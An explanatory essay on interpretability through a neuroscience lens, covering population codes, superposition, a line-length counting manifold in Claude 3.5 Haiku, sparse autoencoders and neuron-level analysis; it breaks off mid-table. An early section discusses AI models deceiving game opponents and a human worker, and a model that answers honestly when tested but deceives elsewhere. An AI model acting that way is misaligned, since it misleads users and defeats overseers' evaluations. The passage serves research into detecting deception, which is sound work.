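Ethology is the study of how animals behave naturally. He and colleagues suggest an equivalent for AI, in which researchers examine what models do with real users. For example, researchers could find out which kinds of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) users encounter most often, and try to explain them. The choice of which behaviour to study then depends less on the researchers' intuitions.

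In 1963, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four questions to ask about any behaviour. For a chatbot that invents references to books, they might be:

- **Mechanism:** What inside the network produces the invented references?
- **Development:** Which training data and methods led to this behaviour, and does it change during a conversation?
- **Function:** What effects does it have, and do any of them make people prefer models that do it?
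- **Evolution:** What commercial and technical pressures shaped this type of model?

Interpretability research mostly addresses the first question, but the others can help guide it. For example, if users rate answers with references more highly, the model's tendency to give references may have more to do with the expected format of an answer than with its memory of books.

Natural behaviour is not always easy to identify. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) argues that species such as rodents and humans adapt to so many environments that they may have no native habitat. The same seems true of a chatbot that people use for homework, programming and company. Its most common behaviours with one group of users may be rare with another.

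### What counts as deception?

He et al. use deception to show how work at each of Marr's levels depends on work at the others. AI models have given false information to other players to win a game, and to a human worker to get a task done. Anyone who wants to find the parts of a model responsible for deception must first decide which outputs count as deception. For example, they must decide when a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" (the answer is Canberra) counts.

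| Situation | Model's output | Is it false? | Does the model normally answer correctly? | Does misleading the user help the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | "Sydney" | Yes | No | No |
| The user requests a wrong answer for a quiz | "Sydney" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model is competing against the user | "Sydney" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model is competing against the user | "Sydney is the largest city" | No | Yes | Yes |

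If researchers define deception as making false statements, they will include honest mistakes and wrong answers given on request, but leave out true statements that mislead. At the algorithmic level, they would then look for a pattern of activations that separates false answers from true ones. At the implementation level, they might find the parts of the network that produce this pattern and switch them off. If false answers became rarer, they could conclude that they had removed the model's ability to deceive, when it might only have become worse at writing wrong answers for quizzes and might still mislead its opponents with true statements.

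A better definition of deception is misleading someone in a way that helps the model achieve a goal. This is harder to apply, because one answer isn't enough to show whether the model misled someone to achieve a goal. He and colleagues recommend varying the prompts, the training data and the design of the model to find out when deception occurs. In the example, researchers could change the rules so that the model no longer gains from the user's mistakes. The two competitive answers should then become rarer, while the honest mistake stays just as common.

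Even a careful experiment can fail if the model detects that it is being tested. For example, a model that answers honestly in the laboratory but deceives people elsewhere would give researchers studying deception no examples of it. They can partly check for this by comparing their results with records of ordinary use.

The two competitive answers might also come from different algorithms, one that replaces the right answer with a false one and another that selects a misleading truth. The word "deception" would then cover two mechanisms, as Buzsáki warned. Researchers would need to compare the network's activations in the two cases to find out whether the algorithms differ.

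## How can a group of neurons carry what no single neuron carries?

Comparing a network's activations in two situations means comparing thousands of numbers. Examining them one neuron at a time can miss information that exists only in the joint activity of many neurons. Neuroscientists call this a *population code*. A well-known example comes from the part of the brain that controls the arm.

### Precise answers from broad tuning

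A *tuning curve* plots a neuron's average response against some property of an input or a movement. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that were moving their arms. Each neuron was most active for movements in one direction, its *preferred direction*, but was also active for movements in many others. Yet the monkeys could aim their arms precisely.

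For movements in two dimensions, *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the tuning curve as *b* + *k* cos(*θ* − *θ*ₚ). Here *θ* is the direction of movement, *θ*ₚ is the neuron's preferred direction, *b* is its average activity, and *k* is how far its activity rises above that average at the peak.

Suppose four neurons prefer right (0°), up (90°), left (180°) and down (270°), and that *b* is 20 spikes per second and *k* is 10. During a movement at 30°, the neuron that prefers right fires 28.7 times per second. It would fire just as often at −30°, so its rate can't distinguish the two. Directions near its peak are also hard to tell apart, because its rate falls by only 0.15 spikes per second between 0° and 10°.

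Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the neurons into a *population vector*. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, and the arrow's length is how far the neuron's activity is from its average. If the activity is below average, the arrow points the opposite way.

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second at 30° | Difference from average | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
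| Up | 25.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 up |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 up |

The arrows add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 up, which is an angle of 30°. In the monkeys, the population vector likewise pointed in the direction of the movement.

Adding the arrows also reduces the effect of noise. If the neuron that prefers up fires 27 times per second instead of 25, the population vector points to 34.7°, an error of less than 5°. That neuron's rate alone would give either 44.4° or 135.6°. The method works best when the preferred directions are evenly spread. With a second neuron that prefers right, the population vector for the same movement points to 21° instead of 30°, even without noise.

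Four neurons can be enough to locate a touch on a leech, according to experiments described in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025). Each segment of the leech's body has four pressure-sensing neurons whose cosine tuning curves peak at evenly spaced points around the body. Together, their spike counts locate a touch with a typical error of 3% of the circumference. The leech bends away from a touch, but the bend is accurate only to within 8%, so these neurons supply more than enough information to guide it.

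This doesn't prove that the leech or the monkey calculates a population vector, because researchers can add up the arrows whether or not anything in the brain does. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* favours an account of motor cortex in which the activity at each moment produces the activity at the next, rather than one in which neurons stand for directions.

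The same arithmetic applies to artificial networks. The rightward part of the population vector is the first neuron's activity minus the third's, which is a direction in the sense used earlier.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neurons in motor cortex don't respond to direction alone. *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later* notes that each neuron's activity reflects several properties of a movement at once, and that nobody could work out all of those properties from its firing rate alone. Researchers once regarded neurons that mix properties as a nuisance, but some kinds of mixing are useful.

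A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to a combination of task variables. Suppose an animal must press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. Let *a* be 1 if the first light is on and 0 if it is off, and define *b* the same way for the second light. One neuron outputs *a* and another outputs *b*. A *linear readout* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold.

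No linear readout of these two neurons can solve the task. If the weights are *u* and *v*, the total is *u* when only the first light is on and *v* when only the second is on, and both of these totals must be above the threshold. The total is 0 when both lights are off and *u* + *v* when both are on, and neither of these may be above the threshold. But each pair of totals adds up to *u* + *v*, so if both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too.

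Adding a third neuron that outputs *ab*, which is 1 only when both lights are on, solves the problem. The readout is then *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

| First light (*a*) | Second light (*b*) | Third neuron (*ab*) | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 in the toy Network A is this kind of neuron, because it is active only when the word is "good" and "not" comes just before it. A neuron that output *a* + *b* would also respond to both lights, but it would not help, because the readout can already add *a* and *b*. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* therefore reserves the term for nonlinear mixing.

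Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term in 2013 for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rigotti's team estimated how many dimensions the neurons' activity occupied across the conditions of a task. The estimate reached the maximum possible, while simulated neurons that each coded one variable fell short of it. The result is partly an extrapolation, because Rigotti's team had to enlarge the recorded population by resampling to get it.

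Neuroscientists have since found such neurons in a task much like the one with the lights. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, animals had to combine the memory of a cue with what they saw to decide whether to turn left or right. Some neurons were active for just one combination of memory and view, and a fairly small group of them accurately indicated where the reward was.

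Whether mixing makes the original variables harder to recover depends on the kind of mixing. Orhan and Ma (2015) modelled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. Averaging reduced how accurately each stimulus could be recovered, and did so more than cutting the strength of the neurons' responses in half. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* found that nonlinear mixing can instead make a code more reliable, even when the task doesn't require a linear readout of combinations.

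Mixed selectivity is weak evidence that a network has learned anything, because random connections also produce it. In a *reservoir* network, the connections between neurons are random and fixed, and training changes only the readout. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of the neurons in such a network.

### More features than neurons

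Mixed selectivity uses extra neurons to make combinations easy to read. The *superposition* hypothesis describes the opposite situation, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A *feature* here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, mentioning a dog or containing computer code. Researchers had speculated about superposition before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks. If it also occurs in large ones, it would help explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

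Suppose a network has to store these three features in only two numbers. It can give them directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for French, (−½, 0.87) for dogs and (−½, −0.87) for code. It stores an input by adding the directions of the features present. It reads a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

A French text without dogs or code is stored as (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for French, −½ for dogs and −½ for code. The two wrong readings are *interference*, which is unavoidable when directions overlap. But neurons that output zero when their total is negative turn both into zeros, leaving 1, 0 and 0.

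| Features present | Readings (French, dogs, code) | After the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, the right features can be read, but only at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel, and the input looks the same as one with no features.

These errors matter little if the features are rarely present together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of inputs. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the third would cause an error in the 1% of inputs that contain the third. The average squared error from sharing is about 1/66 as large. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, sharing would be slightly worse than ignoring one, with an error of 0.56 compared with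 0.50.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of different importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon, where each feature gives its neighbours a false reading of about 0.31, so the threshold has to be higher than zero. Networks with no threshold never stored more features than they had dimensions.

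Larger networks have room for many more features. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Researchers disagree about whether this explains how neurons behave in real language models, and about how well *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to recover the hidden features, work.

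### Telling the codes apart

A neuron that responds to several things could belong to a population with superposition, with mixed selectivity or with neither. Suppose one neuron outputs *a* + *b* and another outputs *a* − *b*. Each responds to both variables, but half their sum is *a* and half their difference is *b*. This is a plain distributed code, with two features in two dimensions, at right angles and without interference.

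Superposition can also occur when only one neuron represents each feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, for a total of 200 features. This works because Python and romance rarely appear in the same passage.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several codes for coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A code with one neuron for each object needs 16 neurons. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs only eight, and is a distributed code that one can understand a part at a time. Four neurons are enough if each object has its own pattern of active and inactive neurons, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers. But with this code, a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

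The code with 16 neurons can distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from a blue circle next to a red square. In the code with eight, both scenes activate the same four neurons, those for red, blue, circle and square. A neuron for red squares has mixed selectivity if we describe objects by colour and shape, but it responds to only one feature if we treat "red square" as a feature. So whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on the variables the researcher chose.

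### The shape of population activity

Nobody can examine every tuning curve when there are thousands of neurons, so researchers take the population view, in which each input gives one point, and study the shape the points form. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each direction, *λ*, measures how spread out the points are in that direction.

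The *participation ratio*, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², uses these variances to estimate how many dimensions the activity occupies. If two directions have a variance of 1 and all others have 0, the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. If those two variances are instead 9 and 1, the ratio is 10²/82, or about 1.2, because one direction has 90% of the variance.

The four motor neurons have a participation ratio of 2. As the direction of movement turns through 360°, their activity traces a circle in a plane within the four-dimensional space. The circle is a *manifold*, which here means a smooth curve or surface. A single number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle, although the circle itself needs two dimensions.

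### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October 2025, is a detailed study of a curve like this in a language model. It examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed width. This is harder than it sounds because the model receives tokens, not individual characters. In one prompt, each line had at most 50 characters, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", had 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line, though a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

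The team found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each has a hill-shaped tuning curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The curves get wider as the count rises, and about two features are active at a time.

The researchers also averaged the activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve similar to a helix. A linear formula could predict the count almost perfectly from the activations, and that result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

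Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve is more useful than a straight line. The first is that 150 positions on a straight line would have to be either very close together or spread over a very large range. The second is that a curve can be rotated. The model has another curve for the width of the previous line, and certain attention heads rotate the two so that they match when the current line is slightly shorter than the limit. A head's output is then largest when the line is about to run out of space. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them, much as several broadly tuned neurons can together give a precise direction.

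Three experiments tested whether the model uses the curve:

- The team removed the directions that contain the curve. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next, and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing the same number of random directions served as a comparison.
- They replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt with other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.
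- They inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, now attended to these characters as well, and the model became less likely to start a new line. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

The third experiment is the most severe test, because the researchers predicted an unusual mistake from the proposed mechanism.

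Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to *place cells*, neurons in rodent brains that are each active when the animal is in a particular place. As the animal runs along a narrow track, its place cells become active one after another. They also compare the features that detect the end of a line to *boundary cells*, which are active at particular distances from a wall. They call these parallels suggestive but imperfect. One difference is that place cells are individual neurons, whereas the model's features are directions in the residual stream that the researchers found with a method related to sparse autoencoders.

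### Counting in other models

Researchers have since found similar curves in models with public weights. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word. Three attention heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence was left. One responded most strongly near the beginning, one in the middle and one at the end.

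The same heads were involved when the prompt didn't state a length. The team showed the model two strings of random characters, each 30 to 50 characters long, and the start of a third. They replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The curves for length and position were aligned in the same way as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the heads were also involved in tasks such as formatting tables. This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to one model or one task.

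T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several models and found that size alone did not determine how well they placed line breaks. It also found that automatically generated descriptions of features often missed the features' role in counting.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative follow-up because its results complicate the earlier findings. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for each character count also form a helix, and removing the three dimensions that contain it makes the model much worse at placing line breaks. The researchers then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where the breaks should go.

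| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in characters | Fit to a perfect helix (1 = exact) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |

Training on the helix alone nearly halved the error. But when Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other changes during training. The model trained directly on line breaks did best, although its helix had barely improved. So Llama-3.1-8B needs the directions that contain the helix, but the neatness of the helix is a poor guide to how well the model counts.

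### When the picture misleads

A smooth curve can be an artifact of the analysis. The variance figures for both counting studies describe averages over many inputs, and averaging removes the differences between inputs with the same count. Individual activations are much noisier. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to read the count from single activations in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was 5 characters.

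The finer details of a curve may also have a mundane explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this rippling pattern without a language model, by taking points on a circle that were similar only to their neighbours and compressing them into five dimensions. The ripples appear whenever many ordered points have to fit into few dimensions, so they aren't evidence of how the model counts.

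Todd and colleagues cite several studies which found that other shapes reflect symmetries and correlations in the training data, as one might expect for the months of the year. Shi and colleagues add that several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also form a circle, so a circle doesn't have to be a single circular feature.

Variance can mislead as well, because a direction with little variance may be essential. In the task with the two lights, if all four combinations are equally common, the activity of the neurons for *a*, *b* and *ab* has a participation ratio of only 2.1, and its third principal component holds about 6% of the variance. A researcher who dropped that component would still keep 94% of the variance, but the four points would then lie in a plane, where no linear readout can separate "exactly one light" from the rest.

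A direction can also have high variance and no effect on the output. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity, one neuron can rise by 10 while the other falls by 10, and the muscle won't move. Kaufman and colleagues proposed that this is how motor cortex can be active while an animal waits for a signal to move. *Cortical activity in the null space* points out that Georgopoulos and colleagues had found that the population vector already pointed towards the coming movement during such a wait, so some of the activity did lie in directions that affect the output. How much is unclear, partly because only one of the two experiments required the monkeys to keep their eyes still, and gaze direction also affects these neurons. Measuring the variance of the activity would not settle the question, because a direction can have the same variance whether or not it affects the muscles.

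## Can a large network be read one neuron at a time?

A network would be easier to explain if each neuron had its own meaning. A researcher could then list what every neuron detects and explain an answer by which neurons were active. Interpretability researchers began with this hope, but many had given it up by 2023. Since October 2026, they have debated whether they gave it up too soon.

### Selective neurons

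The extreme version of this idea in neuroscience is the *grandmother cell*, a neuron that fires only when its owner sees or thinks of their grandmother. Jerome Lettvin of MIT coined the term around 1969 in a made-up story for students. Few neuroscientists think the brain relies on such cells, but some neurons come close. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in a patient's brain that fired for various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for the other people, animals and buildings they showed. They could show only a limited set of pictures, so the neuron may have responded to other things too.

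Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the selectivity of neurons in image networks with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class of images that excites it most, and *μ*₂ is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Suppose there are ten classes, five of which are animals with visible ears.

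| Neuron | Average activations | *μ*₁ | *μ*₂ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat detector | 0.9 for cats, 0.1 for each other class | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cat-and-car neuron | 0.9 for cats and for cars, 0 for the rest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ear detector | 0.9 for the five animals, 0 for the rest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

The index can't distinguish the first two neurons, and it gives the ear detector a low score although its role is clear. So selectivity for a class is a poor measure of how easy a neuron is to understand.

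Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons and found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without it. The networks may still have relied on selective neurons, because other neurons could have compensated for the missing one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) avoided this problem by rewarding some networks during training for having selective neurons and others for not having them. Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower one network's accuracy, and reducing it in another raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. Increasing selectivity made every network less accurate. Image networks therefore don't need neurons devoted to single classes, though they may still need neurons that detect features such as ears.

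### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers usually label a neuron by running the network on many inputs and looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. This often fails. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which makes it *polysemantic*. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic set out to break a small language model into understandable parts, and cited polysemantic neurons as the reason not to use neurons as those parts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that the median neuron in that language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not even guess what it did.

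A neuron's label can be convincing and still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could show a clear pattern in one collection of texts and a different, equally clear pattern in another.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. Keller and Eisenmann report that the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.8 or more for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in the version of GPT-2 studied, or about a third of one per cent.

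Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The plain distributed code described earlier is another. Many researchers, however, concluded that superposition was the cause and that neurons were the wrong unit.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to do this. It takes a vector of activations **x** and calculates a strength *f* for each of a large number of candidate features, setting negative values to zero. It then tries to rebuild **x** by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training adjusts the directions to minimise

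(squared difference between **x** and the rebuilt vector) + *λ* × (sum of all strengths)

where *λ* sets how heavily the second term counts.

The second term is needed because many combinations of strengths can rebuild the same vector. In the earlier example of superposition, the network stored a French text as (1, 0). Strengths of 1 for French, 0 for dogs and 0 for code rebuild this exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 1 and 1, because the directions for dogs and code add up to (−1, 0). The strengths sum to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

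Researchers then label each feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly, as they had done with neurons. In one of the first results, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A related tool, the *transcoder*, predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so researchers can use it in place of the layer. The replacement model of Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier is of this type.

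Later tests exposed several weaknesses, including that the rebuilt vectors leave out a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that passing a model's residual stream through a good autoencoder at one layer makes its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published papers could make this damage look small because they reported it as a fraction of the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. In a strong model, even a small rise in loss can cancel the gains from a lot of training.

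Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Bushnaq's thread that converting losses into computing power is hard and that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". He guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two problems with the features themselves. In *splitting*, one concept breaks into several narrower features, typically when the autoencoder is larger. In *absorption*, a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one has taken over part of its role, so the general feature's label has unexplained exceptions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva) adds that autoencoders often do badly in tests of whether their features cause the model's behaviour. Autoencoders can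 also produce readable features for a network with random weights.

### The return to neurons

Part of the case against analysing networks by neuron rested on an unfair comparison. A feed-forward layer multiplies each neuron's activation by its own fixed vector, then adds up the results. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies that compared autoencoder features with the network's own units used the entries of that sum rather than the neurons' activations, and each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer.

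Arora and colleagues used the activations instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much higher it scored "have" than "has". Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than those made of entries in the sum. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, they needed only about 200 neurons. When they fixed all the other feed-forward neurons at their average activations, the gap between the two scores stayed almost as large. Fixing only those 200 removed most of the gap. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller.

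Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features are effectively neurons, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of most of the models, these features made up roughly half or more of all feature activations. They were also the only features that reappeared consistently when the researchers retrained a transcoder from different starting weights.

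But their results don't show that neurons are enough. In early layers, few of the active transcoder features matched neurons. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific pairs of words. For 1,500 common pairs, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The pair appeared in the transcoder feature's text 76% of the time, but almost never in the neuron's.

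### "Already clean"

The boldest defence of reading networks one neuron at a time is an essay by Cammarata, who helped start the OpenAI project that had found so few interpretable neurons. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that stands to gain if networks turn out to be readable. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and makes the case first with images, then with language.

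Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. If networks dealt with having too few neurons mainly through superposition, one would expect unrelated concepts to share neurons instead.

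Some of the older evidence may reflect the design of older networks and not hold for newer ones. For example, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, better than neurons did. Engineers can also design networks to have neurons that are easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons per feed-forward layer can be active at a time, and finds that most of its neurons each respond to a single concept.

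For language models, Cammarata gives an estimate from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The estimate counts *poles*, the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation, rather than neurons. In most current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums, passes one through a function that turns most negative numbers into nearly zero, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two poles can have different meanings.

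About 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in the OpenAI project at 1.7% by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, methods and definitions, so comparing their figures does not show how much neurons have improved.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's role spreads step by step to related inputs during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

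In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs much more compression, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers carries information to and from 458,752 neurons. If Linsefors is right, the small networks that demonstrated superposition model the residual stream better than the neurons, and both sides are partly correct.

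### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is about how neurons affect a model's output rather than which inputs activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention the name.

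Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, so this finding does not show that each neuron has only one function.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

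*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether reading individual neurons is useful in practice. Neurons chosen for what excites them and what they write detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, with the advantage that neurons need no further training or labels.

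### What counts as one job?

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron in Qwen3-32B that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This could count as one job (the *Titanic* and its era) or as three. In many of the cases where the neuron seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

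A determined reader can find a link between almost any two things. Cats' faces and the fronts of cars both have two round, shiny objects placed symmetrically. That might be why one neuron responds to both, or it might be an explanation made up afterwards. Researchers could check by mixing examples from two different neurons and seeing how often raters still attribute them to a single job. Knowing how the neuron developed during training, as with "do it yourself", also makes an explanation more credible than similarity alone.

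In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements. They group a neuron's activations by which earlier parts of the network caused them and which later parts used them. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family, had either a single group or one group that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

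They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them by prediction:

- A language model that had read the description could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, compared with random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way.
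- The agents could write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most convincing, because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each word and on whether that firing affects the model's behaviour. The first is weaker because a vague label such as "American geography" might be enough to tell passages that excite a neuron for Colorado from random text, even though it would not distinguish Colorado from Utah. testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

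### Weak activations

Most of the evidence that individual neurons are interpretable comes from their strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but clearly less so when they included weaker ones. This difference hardly matters if weak activations have little effect on the network's behaviour.

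In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, the feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over many tokens, so it could hide serious damage to a few. If every token started with the same loss, the loss could have almost quadrupled on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Bushnaq's objection to how researchers reported autoencoder results also applies here, because a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training.

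inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
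|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
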